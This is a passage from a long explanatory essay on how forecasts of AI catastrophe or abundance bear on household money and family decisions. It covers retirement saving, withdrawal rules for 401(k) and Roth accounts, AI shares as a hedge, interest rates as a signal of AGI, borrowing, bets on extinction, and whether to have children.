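None of this explains why anyone would save nothing, as Soares does. The most likely explanation is other income. Suppose a state pension will replace 20% of what a person earns now. In the two-period model with a γ of 3, they save 40% of their income when s is 1 and 26% when s is 0.25. When s is 0.001 they save nothing, because they want to spend only a tenth as much in retirement as they do now, and the pension already gives them more than that. With a γ of 1, they stop saving once s falls to 0.2, which is almost exactly the s of someone twenty years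 from retirement who puts the risk at 55% per decade. So someone with Soares's estimate and an ordinary state pension can reasonably save nothing, while someone with almost the same estimate but a stronger dislike of poverty can reasonably save a lot.

Investment returns matter less than people expect. With a γ of 1, higher returns don't change the share saved, and with a γ of 3 they lower it, because a smaller sum will pay for the same retirement.

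The model also includes only one decision, whereas real savers decide again every year, after seeing what AI has done. This favours saving, because someone who has saved too much can spend more the next year, but catching up after saving too little takes years. Savings also let people leave a job, retrain or look after a parent long before retirement. Mowshowitz told Business Insider that he plans for retirement partly because it makes him and his family more secure.

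The formula also treats a dollar of spending as equally enjoyable at any age, but some things are worth more to a person at 35 than at 70, such as a long trip with parents who can still travel. People with something specific to do now therefore have a good reason to save less than the table suggests. That reason holds even without AI risk, though the risk may prompt them to notice it.

### People who have stopped saving

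Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. He told Business Insider in 2025 that he had a sizeable sum, mostly from shares, and planned to have less money each year. He knew many other AI researchers who were doing the same. His account appears in 虎嗅网's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Business Insider article.

His rule is less drastic than it sounds. Someone with $1 million that earns 3% a year above inflation can spend about $51,000 a year for thirty years, with their savings shrinking every year. Spending about $117,000 a year would use up the money in ten years. Both plans spend down savings, but only the second depends on the forecast being right. Anyone who wants to copy Kokotajlo should therefore check when their money would run out and whether they have a comparable sum to start with.

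Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has also stopped saving for retirement. He said on a podcast that he found it hard to imagine his money sitting in an account until he was 60, when the world would look so different. He may be right about the world, but he could still have to pay rent in it, so his argument would also need to show that savings will be useless.

A 35-year-old without large savings who earns $67,000 and saves 15% of it, or $10,000 a year, until 65 would end up with about $664,000 at a return of 5% a year above inflation. The first ten years of saving would account for half of that. If they stop saving until 45 and the world has not changed beyond recognition, they will have to save about 30% of their income for the next twenty years to retire on the same amount. They would then have lived on all of their income for ten years and 70% of it for twenty, instead of 85%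 throughout.

Halving the savings rate for those ten years is much easier to recover from. It would mean saving about 23% from age 45, which is unpleasant but feasible for many households. Someone who expects to know much more about AI by 2036 can accept this as a consequence of waiting, and decide again then.

Some people spend more without making any major decision. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they were taking an extra, very expensive holiday (*How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, 2023). They could partly afford it because they weren't saving for their children's college education, which they did not expect to happen. The holiday is a one-time expense whatever happens with AI, but not saving for college is a bet they would lose if universities still existed and charged tuition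 when their children reached 18.

### What money is worth to survivors

Savings may also stop mattering for people who survive. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told people in January 2026 not to worry about saving for retirement, and he was still making the argument in October, according to *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. He expects AI and robots to do nearly all work better than people, making goods and services very cheap and giving everyone a "universal high income". IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* contrasts this view with that of Soares, who has stopped saving because he doesn't expect to live to retirement.

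Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, replied that more wealth from AI doesn't guarantee that everybody will share in it. Musk's prediction helps a saver only if machines produce abundance and somebody distributes it before the saver retires. Some things would also stay scarce even in a very rich world. Robots can build more houses, but land near a particular beach or a retiree's grandchildren would still be limited.

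Gleave draws the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. He thinks superintelligent AI could eliminate many jobs, so he saves more than he used to in case he can't earn a living later. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, sees the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children, because he thinks people will then be stuck at whatever economic level they have reached. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, warns against extreme predictions about AI, but he too has increased his savings because of the uncertainty.

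The same calculation can include all of these futures. Suppose a person twenty years from retirement gives a 20% chance to catastrophe, 25% to Musk's abundance, 35% to a normal future and 20% to a hard transition, in which wages collapse and governments share little of the gains. Savings are worth nothing in the first two. If a dollar were worth as much in the hard transition as in the normal future, s would be 0.55, and the person should save noticeably less than usual. But if the hard transition forces them to live on 30% less than they had planned, a γ of 3 makes each dollar about three times as valuable there. Tripling the weight on that future raises s to 0.95, and they should save almost as much as if AI didn't exist.

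With a γ of 1, the same dollar is worth only about 1.4 times as much in the hard transition, and s rises to 0.64. The probabilities are invented and matter less than the general result that a modest chance of a world with low wages and expensive necessities can cancel most of the effect of a much larger chance of extinction or abundance.

The economist Caleb Maresca makes a stronger version of the argument in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In his model, AI takes over human work at an uncertain date, and each household then controls a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth on that date. Households foresee this and compete to build up wealth beforehand. When the shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates before AI arrives rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

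The result depends heavily on the rule for dividing AI labour. If governments taxed the owners and paid everyone an income, the reason to compete would shrink or vanish. The competition is also partly zero-sum, since a household that doubles its savings gains no relative advantage if its neighbours do the same. For an individual, though, the model gives a clear reason why expecting AGI soon could justify saving more, while most people assume it justifies saving less.

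Savings could also be useless to survivors. Shares are only useful if courts enforce ownership, and courts might not do so if AI takes power from people, or if a few people use AI to take power from everyone else. Those futures belong with extinction in this calculation, even though people are still alive in them. Anyone who puts a lot of probability on them has a better reason than Musk's followers to save less.

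According to Mint, seven experts on personal finance and AI told Business Insider in January that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy. Kirsch understands why some researchers stop saving, but he wouldn't recommend it either, because the outcome is very uncertain and people can still influence it.

### Savers during the Cold War

Earlier generations faced a similar problem with the threat of nuclear war, and a few economists studied how they responded. In 1986 Joel Slemrod reported that Americans had saved less in years when the Doomsday Clock stood closer to midnight. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the clock to show how close it thinks the world is to destruction. But its hands had moved only eleven times by then, and saving rates change for many other reasons, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

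Slemrod followed this in 1990 with a comparison of twenty rich OECD countries, using polls to find the share of people in each who expected a world war. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, people saved 4.1 percentage points less of their income.

That effect is too big to take literally. Even if an extra 10% of a country's people expected war and all of them stopped saving, the national saving rate would fall by 4.1 points only if they had been saving 41% of their income. By the model above, if 10% of people move from an s of 1 to an s of 0.5, and everyone would otherwise save 15%, the national rate should fall by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Perhaps the poll answers reflected a wider pessimism that also led people who didn't expect war to save less. More probably, the countries also differed in pensions, taxes, borrowing or habits in ways that happened to correlate with the poll answers.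 Twenty observations are too few to separate these explanations.

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems. Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett used surveys of Americans from 1990, when the Cold War was ending. People who had come to think nuclear war was less likely said more often that they were saving more. This is better evidence that fear affects saving, because it compares people living under the same tax laws. It still relies on what people remembered about their own finances, and someone with a good new job might feel more hopeful about both money and the world.

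Taken together, the studies make it plausible that fear of a catastrophe lowers saving, but they don't give a reliable size for the effect.

Mowshowitz gave no source for his story about the RAND Corporation's pensions, but at least one former employee's account supports it. Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had not signed up for its generous retirement plan because, in his late twenties, he did not believe he would live to collect. He died in 2023 at the age of 92.

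Ellsberg's memoir, written almost sixty years later, is good evidence about him but weak evidence that RAND's staff in general went without pensions. His own choice to go without one was doubtful even given his beliefs. At 5% a year above inflation, $1,000 saved in 1959 would have grown to about $6,100 by 1996, when he turned 65. So even without his employer's contribution, saving was worth more on average than spending unless he put his chance of reaching 65 below about one in six. He may well have, since he had seen the war plans.

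### Locked accounts

Some people who are willing to save avoid retirement accounts because they might need the money before they retire. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace in 2023 that he wasn't putting money into his 401(k) because he wanted to have access to it in an AI-enabled armed conflict or some other disaster. His concern is reasonable, but withdrawing early from American retirement accounts is easier than most people think.

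The US Internal Revenue Service adds a 10% tax, on top of ordinary income tax, to most withdrawals from retirement accounts before age 59½. It makes exceptions for disability, large medical bills and several other situations. People who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can usually draw on that employer's 401(k) without the extra tax. First-time home buyers can also avoid it on up to $10,000 withdrawn from an individual retirement account (IRA), but not on withdrawals from a 401(k).

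Roth accounts, which people fund with after-tax money, have looser rules. The owner of a Roth IRA can withdraw their contributions at any age and for any reason without tax or penalty, and only the investment gains are restricted. A Roth 401(k) is stricter, because each early withdrawal includes a proportional share of the gains. A commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* suggests moving the money from a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA, which people can usually do once they leave the job.

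Someone with untaxed money in a traditional retirement account can convert some of it to a Roth IRA, pay income tax on that amount for the year of the conversion, and withdraw it five years later without the 10% early-withdrawal penalty. This suits somebody who plans to live on savings while doing unpaid work on AI risk, as long as they start converting about five years before they need the money.

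The next table compares the options for $5,000 of salary, assuming a 24% income tax rate and a 15% tax on investment gains. In the first column, the money grows by 30% and the saver withdraws all of it early. In the second, the money quadruples and the saver withdraws it after age 59½.

| | Withdrawn early | Withdrawn after 59½ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investment account | $4,770 | $13,490 |
| Roth IRA | $4,550 | $15,200 |
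| Traditional 401(k) | $4,290 | $15,200 |
| Traditional 401(k), 12% tax rate on withdrawal | $5,070 | $17,600 |
| Traditional 401(k) with a 50% employer match | $6,440 | $22,800 |

The employer match makes the biggest difference. If an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar saved, the saver gains far more from the match than they lose to the early-withdrawal penalty, even if they empty the account after a few years, provided they stay in the job long enough to keep the employer's share. Someone who turns down a match because they expect a catastrophe gives up part of their pay.

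Without a match, a saver who withdraws early from a traditional 401(k) ends up with about $480 (10%) less than in an ordinary account, while one who waits until retirement ends up with about $1,710 more. The 401(k) is therefore better on average if the saver thinks there is at least a 22% chance that they will wait, counting only the futures in which they can spend the money. Extinction doesn't affect this comparison because it makes both accounts equally worthless. A high p(doom) can be a reason to save less, but not to avoid the 401(k) for whatever the person does save.

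The fourth row applies to people who withdraw the money in a year when they earn little, perhaps because they have quit their job or AI has replaced them. Their lower tax rate saves them more than the penalty costs. Many of these savers have this kind of emergency in mind.

A 401(k) is still a poor place for money that someone may need while they stay in the same job. Many plans let current employees under 59½ take money out only through a hardship withdrawal, which requires proof, or a loan, usually limited to half the balance or $50,000, whichever is less. Mowshowitz describes emptying the account in about a week, but that is realistic mainly for people who have left the employer. Hendrycks's emergency fund should therefore be in an ordinary account or in Roth IRA contributions, so he can use the 401(k) for the rest.

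Other countries restrict early pension withdrawals more tightly. In Britain, most people can't withdraw money from a private pension before age 55, rising to 57 in April 2028, and the tax on earlier withdrawals can reach 55%. British savers who are worried about the next ten years have good reason to pay in enough to get their employer's full contribution and put any further savings into an ISA, a tax-free account that generally allows withdrawals at any time.

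## Investing, borrowing and betting on the forecast

An AI forecast that makes someone doubt the value of a pension may also give them a reason to own AI shares, avoid long-term bonds or take out a large loan. Some critics argue that people who really expected a catastrophe would already have bet on it. But nobody could benefit from a bet that pays only after a catastrophe, so what the world would be like when a bet pays matters as much as how likely it is to pay.

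### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

For most working people, future wages are worth more than everything they own. A 35-year-old translator who earns $60,000 a year can expect to earn about $1.8 million more by 65. If AI takes over translation in 2031, she loses most of that, while the companies supplying the AI probably make large profits. Owning some of their shares would make up part of her loss. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares fall but she keeps her job.

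AI shares provide little insurance against job loss for someone without much money. Suppose she earns $5,000 a month, has $50,000 in savings and puts half of it into AI shares, which quadruple as her job disappears. She gains $75,000, or fifteen months' pay.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, works out how this kind of insurance affects share prices. His model includes a small yearly chance of a singularity, a sudden leap in what AI can produce. When it comes, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. The gains go to owners of private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and shares in firms that don't exist yet. The household can't buy these, but it can buy public AI shares, which pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% afterwards. Their dividends more than triple, while those of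 other companies rise by a fifth.

The household has a γ of 4 on the previous section's measure of how strongly people dislike being poor. A dollar is therefore worth about three times as much to it after the fall, so it will pay extra for shares that do well then. The table gives the resulting prices as multiples of one year's dividends.

| Chance of a singularity per year | Share of singularities that end in extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
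|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction lowers the price of AI shares because the insurance pays only if there is a household left to receive the money.

Because AI shares are priced high, investors pay for the insurance through lower returns. In the third row, for as long as no singularity happens, AI shares return about 5.8% a year and other shares 9.7%, so the translator would give up roughly $950 a year on her $25,000 of AI shares. If prices already reflect everyone's wish for insurance, she has a reason to hold more AI shares than the average investor only if AI threatens her wages more than theirs, or if she thinks AGI is more likely than they do.

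Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the paper from his outline, apart from the preface and most of one appendix. He warns that one proposition, about households choosing to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The share prices don't depend on that proposition, but they do depend on the assumed sizes of the singularity and of the household's loss. In a variant where output rises tenfold, the household's consumption halves if nobody helps it. A 30% tax on the AI owners would raise that consumption to 3.5 times its old level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. Government policy would then matter far more to the translator than her assets.

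Private AI companies are also starting to open up to public investors. Anthropic's flotation was due on 19 November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. But people who buy at that point have missed the company's rise to an enormous valuation, and they still can't buy shares in firms that haven't been founded yet.

Adam Gleave, who saves more because he fears losing his income to AI, keeps about half his portfolio in broad global index funds, according to Ημέρα. He also holds shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, and in the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix, as well as VanEck's semiconductor fund. He says that if AI turns out not to matter much, he will lose money but have many years of earnings in which to make it back. A 60-year-old would have less time to recover. Broad indices include the big chipmakers and technology companies, so even the index-fund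 half of his portfolio is partly a bet on AI.

Gleave's earnings may also depend on AI more than he suggests, because a slump in AI companies would probably shrink donations to safety groups such as FAR.AI, though he could presumably find other work. An engineer at a frontier company is more exposed. In a slump, she could lose her job in the same month that her vested shares and savings lose value, so she should hold fewer AI shares than average.

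### Whether buying shares speeds up AI

Roman Yampolskiy pays the maximum into his pension but refuses to invest directly in laboratories that develop advanced AI. People who refuse usually argue that investment gives these companies more money and ambition, and so brings AGI closer.

Buying a share on the stock market gives money to the seller, not the company. The company benefits indirectly, because extra demand raises the price at which it can sell new shares or issue them to staff as pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells $30 billion of new shares this year, and each dollar invested raises its market value by a dollar. Buying $10,000 of its shares would raise the price by one part in 100 million, so the company would collect an extra $300. If each dollar raised the value by five dollars, a high estimate for a single company, it would collect an extra $1,500. Buying shares in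 a flotation does send money to the company, but if the offer is oversubscribed, someone else would have bought them.

The claim is therefore true, but the effect is usually small. A person who buys $10,000 of shares and gives $1,000 of the profits to AI safety has probably done more good than harm, if the donation achieves anything.

Mowshowitz advised in 2023 against investing in any AI company that might be short of funds. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which had so much cash that their share prices hardly affected their plans. That exception is weaker now because several of the large technology companies have since borrowed heavily to build data centres. By his test, the most doubtful of Gleave's holdings are CoreWeave and Nebius, which need constant outside funding to expand. Yampolskiy's rule would allow both, since neither is a laboratory. Anyone who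 wants to avoid speeding up AI should probably care more about which companies need the money than about which ones train models. Mowshowitz told Business Insider that his own investments based on his views about AI had paid off, but he didn't name them.

Owning shares can also bias an outsider's view of a pause, just as it can for employees paid in them. For people whose opinions on AI influence others, this risk of bias is a better reason to stick to broad funds than the extra $300.

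### Interest rates as a forecast of AGI

If many investors expected AGI soon, it ought to affect the price of lending as well as the price of shares. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, made this argument in a forum post in early 2023. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either way fewer people want to lend, and borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The standard formula is the Ramsey rule:

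- r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how much they dislike uneven spending over time (in standard models it is the same number as γ). With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, a common definition of an AI-driven growth explosion, gives 31%.

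Rates at the time were far below that. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%, and had been below zero that March. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in the autumn of 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. The American 30-year rate has since risen, and was around 2.5% for most of 2025. Anyone who made that bet did well, but 2.5% is ordinary by historical standards, and large government deficits could explain the rise on their own.

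The formula also shows how much extinction risk a rate of 2.5% could include. A yearly chance of extinction is part of ρ, so it adds to the real rate almost point for point. Rates would be about one point higher if investors shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade, and about seven points higher if they shared Nate Soares's 50%. Investors clearly don't believe Soares, but a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed among the other things that move rates.

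In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries and found that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. There is almost no direct evidence for the other half of the argument, that fear of extinction also raises rates.

The objections mostly concern who saves and why. Uncertainty alone can make people save more, which lowers rates. The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought new things worth buying, such as a treatment that added twenty healthy years, people might save hard to afford them.

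Inequality is a bigger problem. Chow and colleagues had replied that asset prices reflect the wishes of the rich, who would stop saving if they expected to become richer still. Caleb Maresca's earlier model, in which households compete for wealth before AGI, gave very high interest rates. His later model gives the opposite result because different people end up with the gains. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the later model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Good news about AI enriches people who own risky assets, but the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less, so they save more.

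Recent evidence fits the second model better. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. The market seems to have reacted to AI, but in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predict.

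Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a simple model, the average fall would mean that investors had lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. This is hard to accept because, if the effects lasted, 30 releases would have lowered the estimate by about three points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate above 3% a year, or more than a quarter per decade. Andrews and Farboodi also list other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. The finding may depend on which releases are included. An earlier version of the study covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and when *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) added open models, which anyone can download, the cumulative effect became hard to distinguish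 from zero.

A rise in rates would be ambiguous too, because rates could rise a good deal even if no investor had thought about extinction. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that real rates will go up for a considerable time because companies will need huge sums to build AI and because AI will make capital more productive.

Markets are a particularly poor guide to the risk of sudden extinction, because investors can't profit from predicting it. An investor who thinks bond prices don't reflect the risk gains only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. If the catastrophe comes without warning, the investor gains nothing and so has no reason to trade on the prediction. Low interest rates are better evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, although Maresca's second model weakens even that evidence.

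Households can use the argument without deciding who is right. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that pays only at maturity would lose about 58% of its value if the real rate rose from 2.5% to 5.5%. Someone who expects advanced AI soon has good reason to avoid such bonds unless they plan to hold them to maturity.

### Borrowing against a short future

Except for mortgages, Mowshowitz advises against borrowing as much as possible now on the chance that the world ends within ten years and the debt never has to be repaid. Most loans have to be repaid in futures where the borrower is alive and needs money.

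Suppose somebody borrows $30,000 for five years at 12%. The payments are $667 a month, starting next month, and total about $40,000. A borrower who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% per decade would estimate a 71% chance of living to make the last payment and an average repayment of about $33,700, which is still more than the $30,000 borrowed.

The loan breaks even when the yearly chance of catastrophe is roughly as high as the interest rate. At 12%, compounded monthly, the break-even risk is about 11% a year, or 70% over a decade. Inflation of 2.5% a year, which makes the later payments cheaper in real terms, lowers the ten-year figure to about 61%.

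These averages treat every dollar as equally valuable, which makes the loan look better than it is. In one of the futures where the borrower survives, they face the hard transition described in the previous section, when each dollar is worth far more to them than it is today. A borrower who had spent the $30,000 on travel would then have debts and no salary.

Lenders also offer credit according to income, and the plan would need a large unsecured loan with nothing due for ten years, which few of them will make. Credit used up in 2026 isn't available in an emergency in 2029. Mowshowitz adds that borrowing more hardly changes when a person runs out of money. Someone who borrows until 2033 and intends to repay must start saving well before then, and taking a loan with no intention of repaying it can be fraud.

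He considers the strongest case against his own advice, that of a person who is almost sure that AGI will arrive by 2050 and kill everyone. That person's debt could still fall due long before then, perhaps just before the money would have mattered most. He thinks borrowing makes sense only for someone who is very confident about both the speed and the size of the change and has an excellent use for the money now. As one such use, Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists borrow cheaply to fund AI safety work.

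A fixed-rate mortgage avoids several of these problems. The rate is lower because the lender can take the house if the borrower defaults, the term can be thirty years, and many countries give mortgages favourable tax treatment. By the break-even rule, borrowing at 6.5% is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 6.3% a year, so someone who puts the risk at 50% per decade (6.7% a year) comes out slightly ahead. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible may want the same mortgage anyway, to buy a home to live in.

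The fixed rate is also a small bet on the interest-rate argument. The monthly payment on a $300,000 mortgage at 6.5% stays at about $1,900 whatever happens to rates. If AI made prices and wages rise by 5% a year, that payment would be worth about $1,160 in today's money after ten years. If rates fall, an American borrower can usually refinance. In Britain most fixed rates last only two to five years, so borrowers there get much less protection from rising rates.

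A mortgage adds to the risk that AI shares are meant to hedge, because payments continue if wages stop. The house also ties its owner to one place, and selling it takes months. A buyer who fears for their job should keep perhaps a year's payments, about $23,000 in this example, in savings they can withdraw quickly.

### Whether behaviour is a fair test of belief

Cowen and another economist, Bryan Caplan, have repeatedly challenged people who fear AI to bet money on their forecasts. A computer science professor told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided answering. Bloom guessed that the professor's beliefs had no effect on how he lived.

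The challenge is fair to someone who says 99%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is a risk of 37% a year, and by the break-even rule even credit card debt would be worth taking on. Someone who says that and lives exactly like their neighbours owes an explanation. The challenge is much less fair to most people in this debate, because a risk of 50% per decade justifies a mortgage but not a personal loan, and 10% per decade hardly changes any household decision.

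Cowen suggests that worried people sell shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, or buy options that pay out when prices swing violently. Both bets work only if investors panic long enough before the catastrophe for the bettor to spend the winnings. Short sellers can also lose by betting too early. Nvidia's share price rose more than tenfold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a pessimist who sold it short at the start of that period would have lost heavily, even if their fears about AI later prove right.

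Caplan did get one worried person to bet. In 2017 he paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date. Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save humanity.

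The bet is effectively a loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky at 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan's other investments would also be worthless after extinction, so he should accept whenever 5.5% is better than he could earn elsewhere, however likely he thinks extinction is. Yudkowsky can expect to gain if he spends the $100 and thinks he has less than an even chance of having to repay. Accepting the bet is therefore some evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs but almost none of Caplan's, and with only $100 at stake, neither man had much reason to calculate.

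There is a better test of sincerity, though it involved a religious prophecy rather than AI. Followers of the Christian broadcaster Harold Camping believed that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011. *The Economics of Faith* (2016), by Augenblick, Cunha, Dal Bó and Rao, reports an experiment run shortly before that date, which offered about fifty people a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. A little under half were Camping's followers, and the rest were Seventh-day Adventists, who expect the Second Coming but had set no date for it. Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5 over every larger amount, while the Adventists would generally wait for a few dollars more.

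People might also take $5 now because they don't trust strangers to pay them later, but the Adventists in the comparison group had the same reason for distrust and were happy to wait. Turning down $500 later for $5 now implies that someone sees less than a 1% chance of being able to use the money, so Camping's followers meant what they said. They were still wrong, and the amount they were willing to give up didn't indicate whether their forecast was right.

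The same offer would reveal nothing about someone who fears AI. A person with Soares's estimate thinks there is about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in any four weeks, and should want an extra three cents to wait. A person with Hubinger's estimate should want less than half a cent. This kind of test works only when people are certain that the catastrophe will happen on a particular date, as Camping's followers were.

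Chow and colleagues collected several studies showing that people act on firm news about how long they will live. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A genetic test is far more reliable than any forecast of AGI, so these studies don't show that worried AI researchers are insincere. They suggest that behaviour would change a lot if the forecasts became much firmer.

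Mowshowitz draws the same distinction. It is reasonable to check whether people who claim that the world is definitely about to end are acting accordingly. But if they claim only that it might end, at an unknown date, most normal behaviour still makes sense, and demanding dramatic proof of their belief becomes a trap. He also warns against concluding that the possibility of doom can be ignored because nobody will bet everything on it. He says that satisfying people who ask why one's bridges are still standing is a really bad reason to burn them.

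Dramatic proof of belief can also backfire. An adviser who warns a minister that AI is dangerous will be more persuasive if she has a pension and a normal house than if she has spent her savings on a bunker. Visible sacrifice is most convincing when it follows from the belief, as it does with careers and donations. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, and *AI #195* reports that he has since pledged to donate his equity.

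Bets on nearer events test the reasoning behind a forecast better than bets on extinction. Someone who expects AI to complete month-long software projects without help by the end of 2027 can bet a sceptic on that, with a third person to judge the result, and both will very probably be alive to settle the bet. Losing several such bets in a row would be a good reason to lengthen the timeline and adjust any plans that depend on it to match.

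## Partners, having children, and what to tell the family

A household can change most of its financial plans if a forecast turns out wrong, but it can't undo having a child, and that decision also affects someone who doesn't exist yet.

### Reasons for and against having a child

Mowshowitz tells readers worried about AI to have children anyway. He thinks children make the world better even if the world then ends, and he would much rather exist for a bit than never exist. He also thinks they give parents hope, something to protect and more standing with other people. Children take up free time, but he thinks people can do only so much creative work in a day anyway. He would consider different advice only for the very few people uniquely placed to reduce the risk, and he tells readers they aren't among them.

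His claim about work is the weakest part. Julia Wise, an effective altruist and mother of three in Boston, writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that she doesn't really believe the theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially for mothers. A 2019 study of Danish records by Kleven, Landais and Søgaard supports her doubts. It found that after a first child, women's earnings fell about 20% behind men's in the long run, while fathers' earnings hardly changed. Earnings are a rough measure of useful work, but a loss of that size would matter to someone who thinks the next five years are decisive. Wise thinks it is valid to put either family or work first, but that it would be corrosive for a field to treat giving up children as a sign of dedication.

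Other people hold back from having children, for the child's sake or their own. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) reports that David Krueger of Evitable has no children, partly because of what might happen if people lose control of AI. In *Hold off from having kids because of AI*, Das (2023) reports that Mo Gawdat, formerly chief business officer of Google's research arm X, advised people without children to postpone having them. Shammas also describes Molly Kinder, who read the extinction warnings on her way home from dropping her children at school and stopped in the street. She had studied AI's effects on jobs for years, but she felt this fear as a mother.

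The heads of the AI companies sound much calmer. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thinks it is a great time to have a kid, and Sam Altman isn't worried about children growing up with AI, according to *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*. Both would find it hard to say otherwise while selling AI, but Altman has also become a father, which is better evidence of his view than his remarks are.

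The table shows what three estimates of the risk from AI would mean for a child born now, assuming that the yearly chance of extinction stays constant and that the child would otherwise live to 80.

| | Chance of reaching 18 | Average length of life |
|---|---|---|
| No AI risk | 99% | 80 years |
| 25% by 2100 | 93% | 69 years |
| 10% per decade | 83% | 54 years |
| 50% per decade | 29% | 14 years |

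(The last three rows leave out ordinary child mortality, which would lower the first column by about one point. If the danger passes once AGI has arrived safely, the figures in the bottom row are much too low.)

About 18% of American children died before their fifth birthday around 1900, according to the historians Preston and Haines. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% per decade would therefore give a child roughly the same chance of reaching 18 as an American baby had then of reaching five. Few people think parents in 1900 were wrong to have children, although many of them had no reliable way to avoid it. Vox's *How AI will shape our children's future* (2023) makes a similar point about 1960, when people had children despite a high threat of nuclear war. Its writer, who was expecting her third child within days, was at peace with raising children in an imperfect world, but AI was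 the one thing that made her apprehensive.

Parents also worry that they will do all the hard work and lose the child before the best years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the first three years with a child reduces a parent's happiness by one unit and every later year adds one unit. On average, the parent gains happiness unless the risk exceeds about 21% a year, or 90% per decade. If each of the first ten years reduced happiness instead, the threshold would fall to about 50% per decade. So for a person with Nate Soares's estimate, having a child for the parent's own happiness would make sense only if they expect to enjoy the early years. This calculation leaves out dread, which would spoil some of the good years for some parents and barely affect others.

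People deciding whether to have a child should also ask whether they would want one if the risk from AI vanished tomorrow, since there are many other reasons not to. Luisa Rodriguez and Robert Wiblin discussed the fall in births on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and mention the rising cost of parents' time and a 20% fall since 1990 in the share of Europeans aged 25 to 35 who are in a relationship. They also note that 61% of young Americans thought parenting was an important part of a flourishing life in 1993, compared with 26% now. Someone who doesn't want children doesn't need an AI forecast to justify that, and giving AI as the reason may mislead a partner into waiting for the outlook to improve.

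### Whether a short life wrongs the child

The ethical question is whether parents wrong a child by having it when they know it may die young, given that the child would otherwise never have existed. Parents who take an existing child on a dangerous journey expose it to a risk it could have avoided. A couple who conceive in 2027 don't make their child worse off in this way, because waiting until 2032 would have given them a different child.

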